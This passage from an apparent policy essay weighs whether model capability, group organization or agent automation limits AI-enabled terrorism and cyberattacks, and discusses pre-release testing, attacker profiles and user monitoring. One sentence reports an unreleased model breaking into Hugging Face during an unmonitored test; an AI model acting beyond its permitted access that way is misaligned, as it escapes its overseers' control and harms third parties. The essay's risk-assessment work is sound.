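| Model capability is the bottleneck | Success of novices and experts in laboratory trials of each new generation; practical troubleshooting | The gap between open-weight and closed models; results of tests before release |
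| AI can do the work of an organization | How long agents work without help; how many decisions people still make | Targets and damage per attacker; the share of serious attacks by fewer than five people |

If organization matters most, threat models should track events like those that preceded Boko Haram's AI units, such as the trainers' visits and the purchase of laptops. None of these is alarming alone, and many harmless organizations do the same. Recovery from failure may be a better indicator, since a group that finds out what went wrong and tries again has shown that it can retain people and knowledge. But outsiders can seldom see this recovery, because a group that fails in private has no reason to announce it.

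Developers could run the proposed trial of individuals and teams, with and without AI, to study the effects of organization without having to find real groups. Zhang recommends that tests meant to represent organized attackers last several sessions and divide the work among participants. Most current tests give a single task to one person or to the model alone.

The capability view has the most developed measurements, but they have gaps. Question-and-answer tests are cheap enough to run on every model, while the best laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. A developer that relies on these tests needs to know how well they predict what people can do in a laboratory, and one trial of older models can't establish that.

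The natural indicator for the third view is output per person. In one part of the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, agents did between 6 and 120 minutes of work for each minute of human work. That range is wide, and the ratio could rise just because the agents became slower or wasted more time, so counting what the attacker achieved would be a better measure.

That count needs a baseline, because skilled individuals broke into many organizations before agents existed. Investigators could build one by recording, for every serious cyberattack with or without AI, how many people took part, how long they worked, how many targets they reached and how much damage they did. If the third view is right, the damage done by the smallest groups should rise faster than the damage done by large ones. The figures would be rough, because the number of people behind an attack is often uncertain.

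### Testing models and tracking groups

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test its own model, while the people who might misuse it are numerous and hidden. Foreign trainers began teaching Boko Haram to use AI in 2023, but the fullest public account appeared three years later. If developers had waited for evidence about the group before adding a safeguard, they would have acted far too late.

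Testing models before release also leaves time to act on the results. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had postponed a model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking and might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

For open-weight models, the only time to act on a capability assessment is before release. On 23 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, it completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its guardrails did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. The decision to release the model was Moonshot's, and the company published the weights four days after the assessment.

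Capability tests can also miss dangers. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that such tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". During one test, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

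One reason to track actors is that a model's test results are hard to interpret without knowing who would use it. The same model can save an expert time and mislead a novice who doesn't notice its mistakes. The actor's budget also matters. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A test run on a small budget may therefore be a fair guide to what a teenager could do but badly underestimate what a state could do.

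Zhang compares this with rating companies on environmental and social standards. Six agencies measured different things, and the correlations between their scores ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. Investors could not tell whether two agencies disagreed about a company or were measuring different things. AI developers could easily end up in the same position.

Tracking actors can mean specifying a hypothetical attacker or watching real people, and only the second requires surveillance. For example, a developer can test how much a model would help a hypothetical team of five trained biologists with $500,000 and a year to spend. Zhang wants developers to publish such profiles in their policies and to explain with each new model how the tests matched them. An outside auditor would check the profiles and explanations, and a public registry would record the profiles before anyone knew the test results,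 just as economists register their trials in advance.

This proposal removes much of the conflict between thresholds and actors, because each threshold would specify an attacker. It would take little work compared with the tests themselves. However, developers could still choose convenient attackers. A company that tests only for lone novices could truthfully report finding little danger, because lone novices usually fail. An auditor would have to check for missing attackers, and at least one profile should be an organized team whose members already have relevant training. Both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and many of the experts who emphasize capability expect such teams to benefit from AI.

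Monitoring users lets a company act against misuse after it releases a model. CBS News reported, for example, that Anthropic blocked scientists who might have been supporting weapons work. Monitoring works only for models the company hosts, and it depends on picking out very few dangerous users among a great many harmless ones.

Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning a serious attack, and a monitoring system catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one harmless user in a thousand. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 other people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous. Human reviewers could narrow this down, but a large share of the people they had to investigate would be biologists and security researchers.

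### What each mistake costs

If developers focus on capability when organization is the bottleneck, much of the burden falls on harmless users. Biologists have to apply for access, useful models arrive late, and companies spend money keeping knowledge from people who could never have acted on it. Meanwhile, developers don't notice when a group improves its training and discipline. Repeated warnings about attacks that never come can also make later warnings less believable, as with the American commission that expected an attack by 2013.

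The opposite mistake could be much worse. A developer might publish a powerful open-weight model because no known group seemed organized enough to misuse it, and then discover that individuals could. If a mistaken release adds the same expected harm every month, an open-weight model that people use for two years does twelve times as much harm as a hosted model that the company restricts when it notices the problem after two months. The delay before Boko Haram's use of AI became public suggests that noticing could take much longer.

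Counting people becomes misleading if AI agents can replace them. An agency that ranked threats by group size would put the hacktivist near the bottom. It might also mistake a group's shrinking for success when the group had only automated some of its work. But an agency that overestimates how well AI agents can replace people could spend its time on many lone hackers who do little damage and neglect the established groups behind the most serious breaches.

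Developers can also track the wrong kind of attack. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and neglect guns and explosives, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people every year. He notes that the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, more than the Boston Marathon bombing, and that the Paris attacks killed 130, compared with 14 in the San Bernardino shooting. He attributes the higher death tolls largely to better knowledge, planning and logistics, and argues that AI can help with all three.

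The comparison is weaker evidence about the role of information than Breaking Defense's article suggests. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training, and the Islamic State organized the attacks in Paris, so experience and organization may explain the difference just as well. The article's remedies also have drawbacks. Stricter limits on translating weapons manuals, for example, would hinder soldiers, historians and people who clear mines.

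But the argument about priorities doesn't depend on those examples. Suppose AI makes conventional terrorism kill 400 more people a year. Raising the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 2,500 would add the same number of expected deaths. Nobody can estimate either effect well enough to know which is larger, so a developer would find it hard to justify testing for only one of them.
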